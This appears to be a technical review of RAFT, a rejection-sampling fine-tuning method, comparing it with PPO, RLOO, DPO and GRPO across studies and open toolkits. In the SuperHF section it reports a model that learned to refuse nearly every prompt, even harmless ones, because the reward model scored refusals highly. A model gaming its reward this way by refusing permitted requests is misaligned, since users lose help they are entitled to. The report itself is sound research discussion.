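Two studies help explain why some training methods cause more forgetting than others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that forgetting depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, while SFT on outside data can end up arbitrarily far from it. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the reduced forgetting in reinforcement learning mainly to training on answers the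 current model has just written, rather than to the KL penalty or the way the algorithm estimates advantages. It also finds that drawing new answers only at the start of each pass through the data may bring much of the benefit.

RAFT does roughly that, so it should forget less than SFT on answers from people or other models. But RAFT's built-in limit on movement applies only within each round, so ten rounds could take the model far from where it began. This fits the steady decline that Lin and colleagues saw, and makes stopping early more attractive once reward gains become small. The smaller Llama 2-Chat models may have been at greater risk of forgetting, since they learned from answers the 70B model wrote.

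## 2023 and 2024: tests by other research groups

In their own comparison, Dong and colleagues found that RAFT gave a better chat model than PPO. On HH-RLHF, RAFT with K = 32 reached an average reward of 2.29, while PPO reached 2.08 with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and 2.16 with 0.05. Seven people compared answers to 100 test prompts without knowing which model had written them. Against the PPO model with a coefficient of 0.1, they preferred RAFT 66 times and PPO 14 times, with 20 ties. Against the one with 0.05, RAFT won 44 comparisons and lost 32, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 preferred RAFT about two-thirds of the time against each PPO model.

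The most thorough test by another group came in February 2024 from Ahmadian and colleagues, mostly at Cohere, who compared RAFT with PPO, DPO and several simpler reinforcement learning algorithms. RAFT beat PPO in every comparison, but RLOO, which samples answers in the same way and trains on all of them instead of only the best ones, did better still.

### How RLOO uses the answers RAFT discards

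RLOO stands for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. It draws K answers to a prompt and compares each one with the average of the others. Its gradient for one prompt is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

where $R$ is the reward after the KL penalty. The average of the other answers does the job of PPO's critic, so RLOO doesn't need to train one.

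Suppose the model writes four answers to the prompt about getting a girlfriend to cook more, with these invented rewards:

| Answer | Reward | Average of the other three | Difference | RLOO weight | RAFT weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook together and take turns | 2.9 | 1.17 | 1.73 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Suggest some new recipes | 2.3 | 1.37 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Offer her something in return | 1.7 | 1.57 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 |
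| Tell her that cooking is her job | −0.5 | 2.30 | −2.80 | −0.70 | 0 |

RAFT trains only on the first answer and discards the rest. RLOO also raises the probability of the second answer, which is nearly as good, and barely changes that of the third. It gives the largest weight to the rude answer, which it makes less likely.

RLOO also weights answers by how much their rewards differ. With two answers, the weights are plus and minus half the difference in reward, so answers with nearly equal rewards barely change the model.

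Like RAFT, RLOO has the advantage that adding 10 points to the reward for every answer to a prompt doesn't change training, because the average reward for the other answers also rises by 10. But as with PPO, the scale of the rewards matters, so RLOO may need new settings for a new reward model.

### Win rates on summaries and chat

Ahmadian and colleagues used two datasets, TL;DR and HH-RLHF. TL;DR, in which the model summarizes a Reddit post, has 93,000 human comparisons for training the reward model. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on both datasets and LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF only. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' output on 1,000 test prompts with the reference summary in TL;DR or the preferred answer in HH-RLHF. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose the trained model.

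| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Pythia | HH-RLHF, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, K = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, K = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, K = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, K = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

REINFORCE here draws one answer per prompt and subtracts the average of all rewards so far from that answer's reward. Vanilla policy gradient treats each token as a separate action, as PPO does, but doesn't use clipping.

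RLOO beats RAFT in all six comparisons at equal K, but some of the leads are small. A win rate near 50% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the leads of 0.8 and 1.6 points on HH-RLHF with K = 4 are weak evidence of a difference. The 4.7-point lead on TL;DR is more convincing. Results also seem to vary between training runs, since RLOO with Pythia on HH-RLHF did 3.9 points worse with four answers than with two, and there is no obvious reason why more answers would hurt.

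RLOO leads RAFT by an average of 5.3 points across the three columns with K = 2, and by 2.4 with K = 4. The smaller lead at K = 4 makes sense because RAFT depends more on K than RLOO does. If rewards are normally distributed, the best answer is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean with K = 2, 1.03 with K = 4 and 2.07 with K = 32. The gap might therefore shrink further at the larger values of K that Dong and colleagues recommend, but Ahmadian and colleagues did not test those.

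Another weakness of the HH-RLHF results is that GPT-4 was instructed to judge only which answer was more helpful, although the dataset includes prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. On those prompts, a model could win by giving dangerous instructions when the reference answer was a refusal. These win rates therefore don't show which method best balances helpfulness and safety.

RAFT and RLOO scored similarly on measures of style. With LLaMA and K = 4, RAFT's answers averaged 62 tokens and RLOO's 61, with equally varied wording. Perplexity was 30.1 for RAFT and 27.6 for RLOO, but with K = 2 RAFT did slightly better, at 28.9 compared with 29.2.

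### Results per sample drawn

RLOO earned higher test reward than RAFT on both datasets when Ahmadian and colleagues plotted reward against the number of answers drawn. With Pythia, RLOO using two answers per prompt matched or beat RAFT using four throughout training. RLOO with two answers also had a higher final win rate than RAFT with four in two of the three columns, and was 1.1 points behind in the third.

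RAFT makes up some of this difference by training on fewer answers. At the speeds Hu and colleagues measured for a 7-billion-parameter model, one pass over 1,024 prompts with K = 4 would take roughly 1,740 seconds for RLOO and 1,220 seconds for RAFT. But RLOO with K = 2 would take only about 870 seconds, and its average win rate was higher than RAFT's with K = 4. RLOO therefore still seems the better use of the hardware, at least for small K.

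Even plain REINFORCE compares well with RAFT on this measure. With one answer per prompt, it was within 1.4 points of RAFT with K = 2 on TL;DR. On HH-RLHF, it was level with RAFT using Pythia and 3.1 points behind using LLaMA.

### RAFT against PPO and DPO

With K = 4, RAFT beat PPO by 5.6 points on TL;DR, 12.9 on HH-RLHF with Pythia and 31.3 with LLaMA. The last figure is suspicious, which weakens what would otherwise look like strong independent support for Dong and colleagues. The LLaMA model trained with PPO wrote answers of only 16.5 tokens on average, about a quarter of the length of RAFT's, so something had probably gone wrong in that run. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RAFT and RLOO, so PPO may have needed more tuning than it got. RAFT also drew four times as many answers per prompt as PPO.

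In each human comparison, DPO makes the preferred answer $y_w$ more likely relative to the rejected one $y_l$ than it was under the reference model. It needs no new answers from the model, and its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

With four samples per prompt (K = 4), RAFT beat DPO by 6.6 points on TL;DR and by 3.1 and 1.4 points on HH-RLHF. With K = 2, RAFT still beat DPO on TL;DR but lost to it on HH-RLHF. DPO's answers were the longest, at 104 tokens. These results make DPO a serious competitor for a group that already has comparison data and cares mainly about cost, since RAFT needs a reward model and at least four samples per prompt to beat it on both datasets.

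Ahmadian and colleagues used only GPT-4 as a judge and did not check its choices against people's. They also did not study reward hacking.

### A stronger KL penalty

Ahmadian and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient when training Pythia on HH-RLHF with two samples per prompt (K = 2). At 0.1, RAFT and RLOO ended up equally far from the starting model, and RLOO had the higher reward. At 0.25, 0.5 and 1, RAFT had the lower reward and also moved further from the starting model, even though the KL penalty is meant to prevent this.

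This is probably because the two methods use the KL penalty differently. Under the optimal policy, every answer to a prompt has the same penalized reward, because if one answer had a higher reward, making it more likely would improve the policy. Once the model reaches that policy, RLOO gives every answer a weight of zero and training stops changing the model. RAFT still trains on the top-ranked answer with full weight, even if it ranked first by chance.

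Dong and colleagues saw no such problem, but they used coefficients of at most 0.1 and K = 8. RLOO, or a version of RAFT with the penalty in the training loss, would work better for someone who needs to keep a model very close to its starting point.

### Two tests with noisy rewards

Two tests of noisy rewards, with quite different set-ups, seem to disagree about RAFT. Dong and colleagues concluded that it was steadier than PPO, while Ahmadian and colleagues called it fragile compared with RLOO.

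| | Dong and colleagues | Ahmadian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compared RAFT with | PPO | RLOO |
| K for RAFT | 32 | Not given (2 in the KL test) |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Added bias | In two of three versions | None |
| Result for RAFT | Close to the run without noise | Much larger drop than RLOO at 3 and 5 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is fairly mild. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the best of 32 answers from the SFT model scored 3.43 and the average answer about 0.77, which suggests that scores for the same prompt had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3. The other test used much stronger noise, with standard deviations of 3 and 5, or variances of 9 and 25. Rewards for the LLaMA models that Ahmadian and colleagues trained with RAFT and RLOO had a variance of about 3, so most of the variation in the noisy rewards came from the noise.

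The value of K also matters. The table shows how far the true score of the answer RAFT keeps is above the average, assuming true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of the noise | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Noise removes the same share of the gain whatever K is, but more of the gain remains when K is large. With K = 32 and noise of 3, the kept answer is still slightly better than with K = 2 and no noise. If the second test used K = 2, as the KL test did, RAFT had very little left to learn from.

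Random noise affects RLOO less because it does not change RLOO's weights on average. Answers that should get a weight of 0.4 may get 0.9 for one prompt and −0.2 for another, but much of the error averages out over a batch of hundreds of prompts. RAFT uses each noisy comparison to decide which answer to keep and which to discard, so noise lowers the average quality of the answers it keeps.

By that reasoning, PPO should also handle random noise well, since it too uses the size of the reward. But PPO, unlike RLOO, has to train a critic on the noisy rewards, and Dong and colleagues think this is part of what slowed it down. The uncentered rewards in that test also made PPO's task harder.

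The findings don't conflict, because RAFT can be steadier than a PPO run with uncentered rewards and still less steady than RLOO. The results also roughly agree at the one noise level the tests share, since Ahmadian and colleagues describe a much larger drop for RAFT only at noise levels 3 and 5. Neither test compares RAFT and RLOO under mild noise when both draw 8 or more answers, which would be the most useful comparison for someone choosing a method.

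### One round of training, judged by people

PPO looks much better in an earlier study. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a system for testing such methods cheaply by using language models in place of human judges. They also collected human judgments, which makes their results more informative than most.

AlpacaFarm (Dubois et al., 2023) compared training methods starting from LLaMA-7B after SFT on 10,000 instructions. One method, which the paper calls expert iteration, amounts to a single round of RAFT. The SFT model generated 16 answers to each of 20,000 instructions and was then fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer to each. Judges compared the trained models' answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

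| Method | Win rate, simulated judges | Win rate, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | – |
| Best of 1,024, without training | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT model | 36.7% | 44.3% |

The models in the first column learned from simulated preferences and those in the second from human ones. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Human judges rated expert iteration 9.4 points below PPO and barely above the SFT model it started from. It also scored below best-of-K sampling, so fine-tuning captured only part of the gain available from selecting responses with the reward model. Dubois and colleagues see this as a reason a more complex algorithm such as PPO might be worthwhile.

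PPO also needed far fewer samples. It performed best after 40 to 80 steps of 512 answers each, or roughly 20,000 to 41,000 answers in total. Expert iteration used 320,000 answers, which took about four hours to sample on eight A100 GPUs, and fine-tuning took up to another hour. PPO took less than two hours.

These results count against a single round of RAFT but are weak evidence about the full method. Dong and colleagues ran 10 to 18 rounds, depending on K, with 2,048 prompts in each. The total, between 20,000 and 37,000 prompts, is about the same as in expert iteration. But their model had improved by the time it answered most of those prompts, while Dubois and colleagues, in their main comparison, collected every answer from the original SFT model.

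Answer length complicates matters further. People preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, expert iteration's 458, best-of-16's 565 and PPO's 624 to 683, depending on when training stopped. This is the same order as the human win rates, if best-of-16 stands in for best-of-1,024. (The two had nearly identical win rates, at about 51%.)

In all three studies, whichever method wrote longer answers also won the comparison between RAFT and PPO. In the two studies that favored RAFT, its answers were about a fifth longer than PPO's (Dong and colleagues) and almost four times as long (Ahmadian and colleagues' LLaMA runs). The longer answers may have been better, since a fuller answer is often more useful. But Dubois and colleagues still found invented facts in the longer answers and could not tell whether accuracy had improved. A comparison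 that controlled for length would be much more convincing than any of these.

### Updating after every prompt

At the other extreme from expert iteration, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, updated the model after every prompt. Their method, also called SuperHF, draws 16 answers to one prompt, trains on the best, and uses the updated model for the next prompt. It does this 2,048 times. The loss for one prompt is

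$$-\log\pi(y^*\mid x)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

where $y^*$ is the best answer. Because the penalty is part of the loss, unlike RAFT's, it can hold the model back whichever answer wins.

The SuperHF paper compared SuperHF with PPO on models based on LLaMA-7B, using LoRA for both and prompts from HH-RLHF and other datasets. Over 100 runs with different settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15% raised the reward. None of the SuperHF runs diverged, and 85% raised the reward. Getting PPO to work took the researchers many months and hundreds of runs, even though they began with settings that Hugging Face had used successfully. PPO's reward varied with the KL penalty, from −2.86 with no penalty to −1.85 with a coefficient of 0.2 and −2.13 with 0.4.

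This supports the claim that methods like RAFT are easier to tune, and it comes from a group that had a stake in SuperHF but not in RAFT. It doesn't show that PPO stays unstable with good settings. When Mukobi and colleagues fixed the best settings and repeated training with 20 random seeds, SuperHF and PPO were about equally consistent.

Starting from an instruction-tuned model, SuperHF earned a clearly higher reward than PPO on new prompts, according to a second reward model. The evidence on the quality of its answers is weaker. GPT-4 compared 640 pairs of answers from eight models and gave SuperHF the highest overall rating. But SuperHF won only 45% of its direct comparisons with PPO, and each of the 28 model pairings had only about 23 comparisons. The results were also inconsistent, since one model beat a second, which beat a third, which beat the first.

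The methods differed more clearly in calibration, which measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, PPO raised the instruction-tuned model's calibration error from 0.0081 to 0.0102, while SuperHF lowered it to 0.0050.

Mukobi and colleagues also varied how many prompts they collected between updates. The average reward fell as that number rose, and it was lowest when they collected answers to all the prompts before training. This suggests that the single-round result in *AlpacaFarm* understates what RAFT can do, and that RAFT's rounds of 2,048 prompts may be too large if reward is the only concern.

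With frequent updates, however, a model can collapse into giving nearly the same reply to many prompts. This happened to SuperHF without the KL penalty, even though it got its highest rewards that way. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, one such model replied, "This conversation cannot continue", and accused the user of violating community standards. It gave similar replies to almost every red-teaming prompt. The reward model evidently gave refusals high scores, and the policy had learned to refuse regardless of the question.

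RRHF collapsed in much the same way when Yuan and colleagues refreshed its answers often, so anyone who shortens RAFT's rounds should probably also add a penalty. The quality of the reward model may matter too, since the one used for SuperHF agreed with people on only 67% of comparisons.

SuperHF took about six times as long to train as PPO. Its code was not built for speed, and training on one prompt at a time makes poor use of a GPU. But *AlpacaFarm* also found PPO faster than best-of-16 training, so neither group's timings support Dong and colleagues' finding that RAFT takes less time. The time saved on tuning is a better argument for the simpler methods. If PPO needs more than about six runs to find good settings and SuperHF works on the first, SuperHF takes less time overall.

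### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

Meta kept rejection sampling for Llama 3, a family of open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters released in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a recipe in which a reward model selects answers for SFT, which is followed by DPO. DPO replaced the PPO used in the last version of Llama 2-Chat. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, Meta also tried PPO for Llama 3 but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better.

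Selected answers play a smaller role here than in RAFT because they are only one of several sources of SFT data. They make up 18.8% of the multilingual SFT data, for example. The model is then trained with DPO, which, unlike RAFT, also learns from rejected answers. A group that likes RAFT's simplicity could copy this combination without using reinforcement learning.

Meta's experience also shows that a reward model alone is often not a good enough filter. For prompts in other languages, Meta checked that answers were in the right language and script before ranking them. High temperatures made answers more creative but also made the model switch languages mid-reply, so Meta used a temperature of 0.6 in the last round. For code, Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade whether selected answers were correct and well written, and kept only those with full marks on both.

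Meta's code filter at first lowered benchmark scores, mainly because it removed too many of the hard prompts. Meta addressed this by revising some of the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. Ranking answers across prompts also removes too many hard prompts. Ranking them per prompt avoids this, but applying a minimum standard afterward can reintroduce the problem.

Meta also found that training on code written by a larger model helped the 8B and 70B models a lot, but training the 405B model on its own code did not help and could even make it worse. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta addressed this by running each program to test it, returning any errors to the model for correction, and keeping only the dialogues that ended with working code. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. The largest model in a family has no better model to learn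 from, so it depends most on a reliable check like this.

The team behind Tülu 3, a family of models with a fully open training recipe, tried rejection sampling but decided against it. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists the technique among the ideas that did not work out, citing the RAFT paper as one example, and reports that the gains were "minimal for the amount of compute required". The team also tried a version of DPO that used fresh answers from the model. After 200,000 training episodes on mathematics problems, this had brought little or no improvement on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and had lowered scores on MATH, a harder set.

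The report on rejection sampling is only a few sentences long and gives no scores, so it is weak evidence against the method in general. The result may also have depended on the model the team started with. RAFT improved a LLaMA-7B model that had been through SFT on the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, many of which were mediocre. A model already trained on much better answers and then with DPO probably has less to gain from training on the best of its own answers.

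## What open toolkits provide, 2023 to 2026

Meta could write its own code for sampling, scoring and training, but smaller groups usually start from an open toolkit. Since 2023, several toolkits have offered RAFT or a similar method. They differ in how many answers they sample, how often they update the model, and whether they keep RAFT's advantage of loading only one model at a time. OpenRLHF's developers had removed their version by late 2026.

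### LMFlow

Several of the researchers who developed RAFT also built and released the LMFlow toolkit. *LMFlow* (Diao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a package that covers continued pre-training, SFT and RLHF, with RAFT as the RLHF method.

The LMFlow code contains a class called `RaftAligner`. The user gives its `align` function a chat model, a set of prompts and a reward model. Two further functions select the training answers, one for each of the ranking rules from 2023:

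| Function | Answers it keeps | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `_get_batch_dataset_top` | The highest-scoring share of the whole batch | 0.2 |
| `_get_batch_dataset_local` | The best of K answers to each prompt | K = 8 |

Both functions limit answers to between 16 and 48 tokens by default. The upper limit is only about 35 words, enough to continue a film review, one of RAFT's first tests. Dong and colleagues allowed 128 tokens in their chat experiments. Someone training a chat model should raise the limit first, because a model trained on answers cut off mid-sentence may learn to stop mid-sentence.

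The class also has a function for cleaning text and another for discarding samples. Both probably date from the early chat experiment in which Dong and colleagues had to remove stray emoji from the answers. They are convenient places to add custom checks, such as a rule against answers in the wrong language.

Because `align` takes the chat model and the reward model together, the program presumably keeps both in memory. A 3-billion-parameter reward model in 16-bit form adds about 6 GB. That is a small addition, but keeping both models loaded gives up part of the memory saving that makes RAFT attractive with larger reward models.

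The documentation also covers the steps before RAFT. The RAFT tutorial in LMFlow's *Examples* starts with SFT, trains a reward model with LoRA, merges the LoRA matrices into that model, and then runs RAFT. Hugging Face's *RLHF 实践中的框架使用与一些坑 (TRL, LMFlow)*, a Chinese tutorial by LMFlow's developers, takes LLaMA-7B through the same stages on eight 40 GB A100 GPUs. It provides a trained reward model based on GPT-Neo-2.7B, so readers can skip that stage, and shows how to run TRL's PPO on the same task. A group that wants to compare the two methods on its own prompts would find this more useful than a RAFT script alone.

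### LMFlow's Robin models

LMFlow's developers also released Robin, a family of chat models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Diao and colleagues describe Robin as instruction-tuned, which suggests that they did not use RAFT to train it. They ran SFT on a mixture of ShareGPT, GPT-4-LLM and BELLE, three existing collections of prompts and answers, chosen partly to balance English and Chinese.

On Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which at the time averaged four benchmarks, Robin's 7B model scored 51.7, compared with 47.6 for the LLaMA model it started from. The 65B model scored 65.2, compared with 58.3 for its starting model. Robin did not use RAFT, so these gains are evidence for the SFT data. The benchmarks would also be a poor test of RAFT because they test knowledge and reasoning more than the quality of a conversation.

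In the LMFlow paper, Diao and colleagues report training a medical version of LLaMA-7B in five hours on a single Nvidia 3090, a consumer graphics card. This is the paper's best-known efficiency figure, but it comes from fine-tuning on medical data and did not involve RAFT. Their RAFT result comes from Dong and colleagues' HH-RLHF experiment, so it is not a second test of the method.

### One round in the RLHFlow repository

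RLHFlow, a project that publishes RLHF code, hosts what Dong and colleagues call the official implementation of RAFT. It has no single program that runs the method. The user runs a series of smaller ones, and each writes a file for the next. With the settings in the instructions, a round goes as follows:

1. Eight copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one on each GPU, divide the prompts among themselves. They write four answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1.0, using the vLLM engine.
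2. A short program merges the eight files.
3. The reward model scores every answer.
4. Another program keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and saves the result as a dataset.
5. Axolotl, a separate open toolkit for fine-tuning, runs SFT on that dataset.

The example prompt set has roughly 2,000 prompts, so the first step produces about 8,000 answers and the fourth keeps about 2,000. If the cooking prompt is among them, the merged file has four answers to it, the scored file has the same answers with their scores, and the final dataset has only the highest-scoring one. All three files stay on disk, so the user can read the kept answers before training on them, or change the selection rule and repeat the last two steps without sampling again.

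Running the programs one after another keeps RAFT's full memory advantage. It also allows generation and training to use separate software environments, which Dong and colleagues recommend because the two often need conflicting versions of the same libraries.

The example does need some changes before it carries out RAFT:

- The sampling command uses Llama 3, but the training command uses a configuration for Gemma 2B, a smaller model from Google. Run as printed, Gemma would train on Llama's best answers. That can work well, as it did when GPT-Neo learned from LLaMA-7B, but the model doesn't learn from its own answers.
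- The instructions cover one round. For a second, the user has to point the sampling command at the newly trained model and choose new prompts. RLHFlow supplies prompt sets numbered for three rounds, some with 20,000 prompts per round.
- The scoring command doesn't name a reward model, so the user has to check which one the program loads. This choice probably matters more than any other setting.
- With the eight-process method, the merged file's name ends in ".json", while the scoring command looks for one ending in ".jsonl".

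The example also samples only four answers per prompt, which gives about half the expected gain of sampling 32. Changing K, the number of answers, only requires editing the sampling and scoring commands, so a group with spare GPU time has little reason to keep the example's value.

The repository's instructions are out of date. They specify vLLM 0.5.4 and mention models such as Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, while OpenRLHF recommended vLLM 0.29.0 by October 2026. Someone with a recent model will probably have to update the sampling environment. This is easier here than in most toolkits because the other programs need only the text files it produces.

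### OpenRLHF's removed script

OpenRLHF also once had a ready-made script. In their 2024 paper, Hu and colleagues list rejection sampling among the toolkit's methods. In a table comparing toolkits, they also tick it for TRL, but not for DeepSpeed-Chat or ColossalChat. The table has only ticks, so readers can't tell from it whether TRL's feature fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers or only picked the best answer for the user.

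A January 2026 copy of a fork of OpenRLHF, Hu and colleagues' toolkit, still lists `train_rejection_sampling_llama.sh`, described as "Best-of-N sampling". OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)*, written for version 0.10.2, states that the developers have removed rejection sampling and advises anyone who needs it to install an older release. Outside reinforcement learning, the project's October 2026 description lists only SFT, reward-model training, and DPO with its close variants.

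The developers removed rejection sampling together with iterative DPO and conditional SFT, which used the same program to generate answers in bulk. They also dropped KTO (another method for learning from preferences), process reward models and knowledge distillation. They give no reasons, but a smaller toolkit is easier to maintain, and RAFT's performance may have had little to do with the decision.

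Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* describes a shift from PPO to DPO and similar methods, which don't sample new answers, and then to GRPO with programs that check answers. The second shift made sampling important again, but mostly for reinforcement learning. OpenRLHF's current *RL Training Guide* uses a mathematics task as its standard example and lists PPO, RLOO, GRPO and several related methods, but not RAFT.

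Staying on an older release is a poor long-term solution because version 0.10.2 also renamed most command-line options, so a group would have to keep its RAFT scripts and its newer scripts in different formats. Rebuilding RAFT from the remaining parts is probably easier. vLLM can generate the answers, OpenRLHF's reward-model server can score them, and a short program can save the best ones for the SFT trainer, which accepts any file of prompts and answers.

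OpenRLHF supports LoRA for SFT, reward models and DPO, but not for reinforcement learning. A group that can train only LoRA matrices could therefore use OpenRLHF to run RAFT, through its SFT trainer, but not RLOO or GRPO.

OpenRLHF has two features that resemble RAFT but work differently. Its developers use "reinforced fine-tuning" (RFT) to mean reinforcement learning with a reward function that the user writes, for example to run a program's tests. Dynamic filtering draws several answers per prompt and trains on only some of the results. The example keeps scores from 0 to 1, which might remove nothing if it applied to single answers marked 0 or 1. The filter therefore presumably looks at each prompt's average score and drops prompts where every answer is right or every answer is wrong. The algorithm then makes the wrong answers to the remaining prompts less likely, whereas RAFT would discard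 them.

### NVIDIA's version runs on two machines

NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by Rejection Sampling* is a tutorial for NeMo-Aligner, a toolkit aimed at large clusters. It uses HH-RLHF, as Dong and colleagues did, and starts from an SFT model. The model generates eight answers to each prompt and is then trained on the best one, the same selection rule as in the final version of RAFT.

NVIDIA's main example updates the model after every 32 prompts, whereas Dong and colleagues collected answers to 2,048 prompts before training. NVIDIA's version therefore makes 64 updates, each with answers from the latest model, over the same number of prompts as one RAFT round. Over the example's 313 steps, the model processes about 10,000 prompts and generates about 80,000 answers.

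In SuperHF and RRHF, frequent updates raised the reward, but without a KL penalty the models gave repetitive replies. NVIDIA's example commands don't set this penalty, so when using them it is safer to read some of the model's answers during training than to rely on the reward alone.

NVIDIA also gives up RAFT's memory advantage for speed. The reward model runs as a server on one machine with eight GPUs, while the chat model generates and trains on another. Unloading and reloading large models after every 32 prompts would take far too long, so frequent updates practically require two machines. This setup still avoids training a critic, but it is poorly suited to a group that chose RAFT because they have only one machine.

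The tutorial shows that NVIDIA considered the method worth supporting. It ends with advice on how to evaluate the trained model but gives no scores, so it provides no evidence of how well this version works.

### What RAFT++ means in ROLL

ROLL is Alibaba's open library for reinforcement learning with language models. Alibaba lists RAFT++ among ROLL's algorithms, along with PPO and several newer methods. Xiong and colleagues introduced the name in 2025 for a version of RAFT that adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. In ROLL, RAFT++ is the GRPO trainer with normalization turned off, and whether it resembles RAFT depends on the rewards.

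GRPO gives each answer to a prompt the weight

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the answers to that prompt. Without normalization, the weight is simply the reward, $\hat A_i=r_i$. The table compares the two with RAFT for prompts with four answers. The mathematics answers get 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the chat rewards are the invented ones for the cooking prompt.

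| Rewards | GRPO | Without normalization | RAFT, best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one right: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mathematics, all wrong: 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 for all | 0 for all | 1 for an arbitrary answer |
| Mathematics, all right: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 for all | 1 for all | 1 for an arbitrary answer |
| Chat: 2.9, 2.3, 1.7, −0.5 | 1.01, 0.54, 0.08, −1.63 | 2.9, 2.3, 1.7, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
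| Chat, all rewards raised by 10 | 1.01, 0.54, 0.08, −1.63 | 12.9, 12.3, 11.7, 9.5 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

With rewards of 0 and 1, turning off normalization produces a form of RAFT, because answers that pass the check get full weight and the rest get none. When every answer to a prompt is wrong, this works better than best-of-K selection, because the model skips the prompt instead of training on a wrong answer. However, an easy prompt with four right answers contributes four examples while a hard prompt with one right answer contributes one, so the training data leans toward easy prompts, though less than it does with ranking across prompts.

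With chat rewards, RAFT's selection step disappears and the model trains on all four answers. Each answer's weight depends on its score, not its rank. Advice that the girlfriend should cook because it's her job gets a weight of −0.5, so training makes the model less likely to give it, whereas RAFT would have ignored it. The update is now REINFORCE with clipping and no baseline.

Such an update is also sensitive to the arbitrary offsets in a reward model's scores. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward for a prompt makes no difference on average, because

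$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[c\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=c\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)=0$$

but four answers are far too few to reach that average. After the 10-point increase, the rude answer has a weight of 9.5, and the model moves toward it almost as strongly as toward the best one. If the four answers' gradients are similar in size and point in unrelated directions, the update becomes about 5.7 times as noisy. Ranking per prompt removes this problem completely, and so does subtracting the average.

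Using RAFT for chat in ROLL would therefore require converting the scores first, giving 1 to the best answer to each prompt and 0 to the others. Both parts of the normalization must also be off. If the trainer subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the wrong mathematics answers in the first row would get −0.25 each. The model would then learn from its wrong answers, which may be useful, but the result would be closer to Dr. GRPO, another algorithm in OpenRLHF.

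### No standard version

In *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the method "one of the most widely used yet least documented" in preference fine-tuning. Lambert adds that it has no standard implementation and that nobody has fully explained why it works so well. It is also hard to place in a training recipe because developers can use it after SFT or after reinforcement learning on either human preferences or tasks with checkable answers.

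The existence of an official RAFT repository doesn't contradict this. Even the versions from RAFT's own authors disagree on basic settings, and the differences between toolkits are large enough to affect results:

| Version | Answers per prompt in the defaults or example | Prompts between updates | Models loaded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues' chat experiments | 8 to 32 | 2,048 | One is enough |
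| LMFlow, best of K | 8 | Set by the user | Probably two |
| RLHFlow | 4 | About 2,000 | One |
| NVIDIA | 8 | 32 | Two, on separate machines |

Lambert himself describes yet another version, a single round in which the developer samples answers from a starting model and fine-tunes that same model on the best ones. This is closer to *AlpacaFarm*'s expert iteration, which barely improved on SFT in human ratings, than to RAFT's repeated rounds. The number of rounds is therefore one of the first things to check when someone reports that "rejection sampling" did or didn't work.

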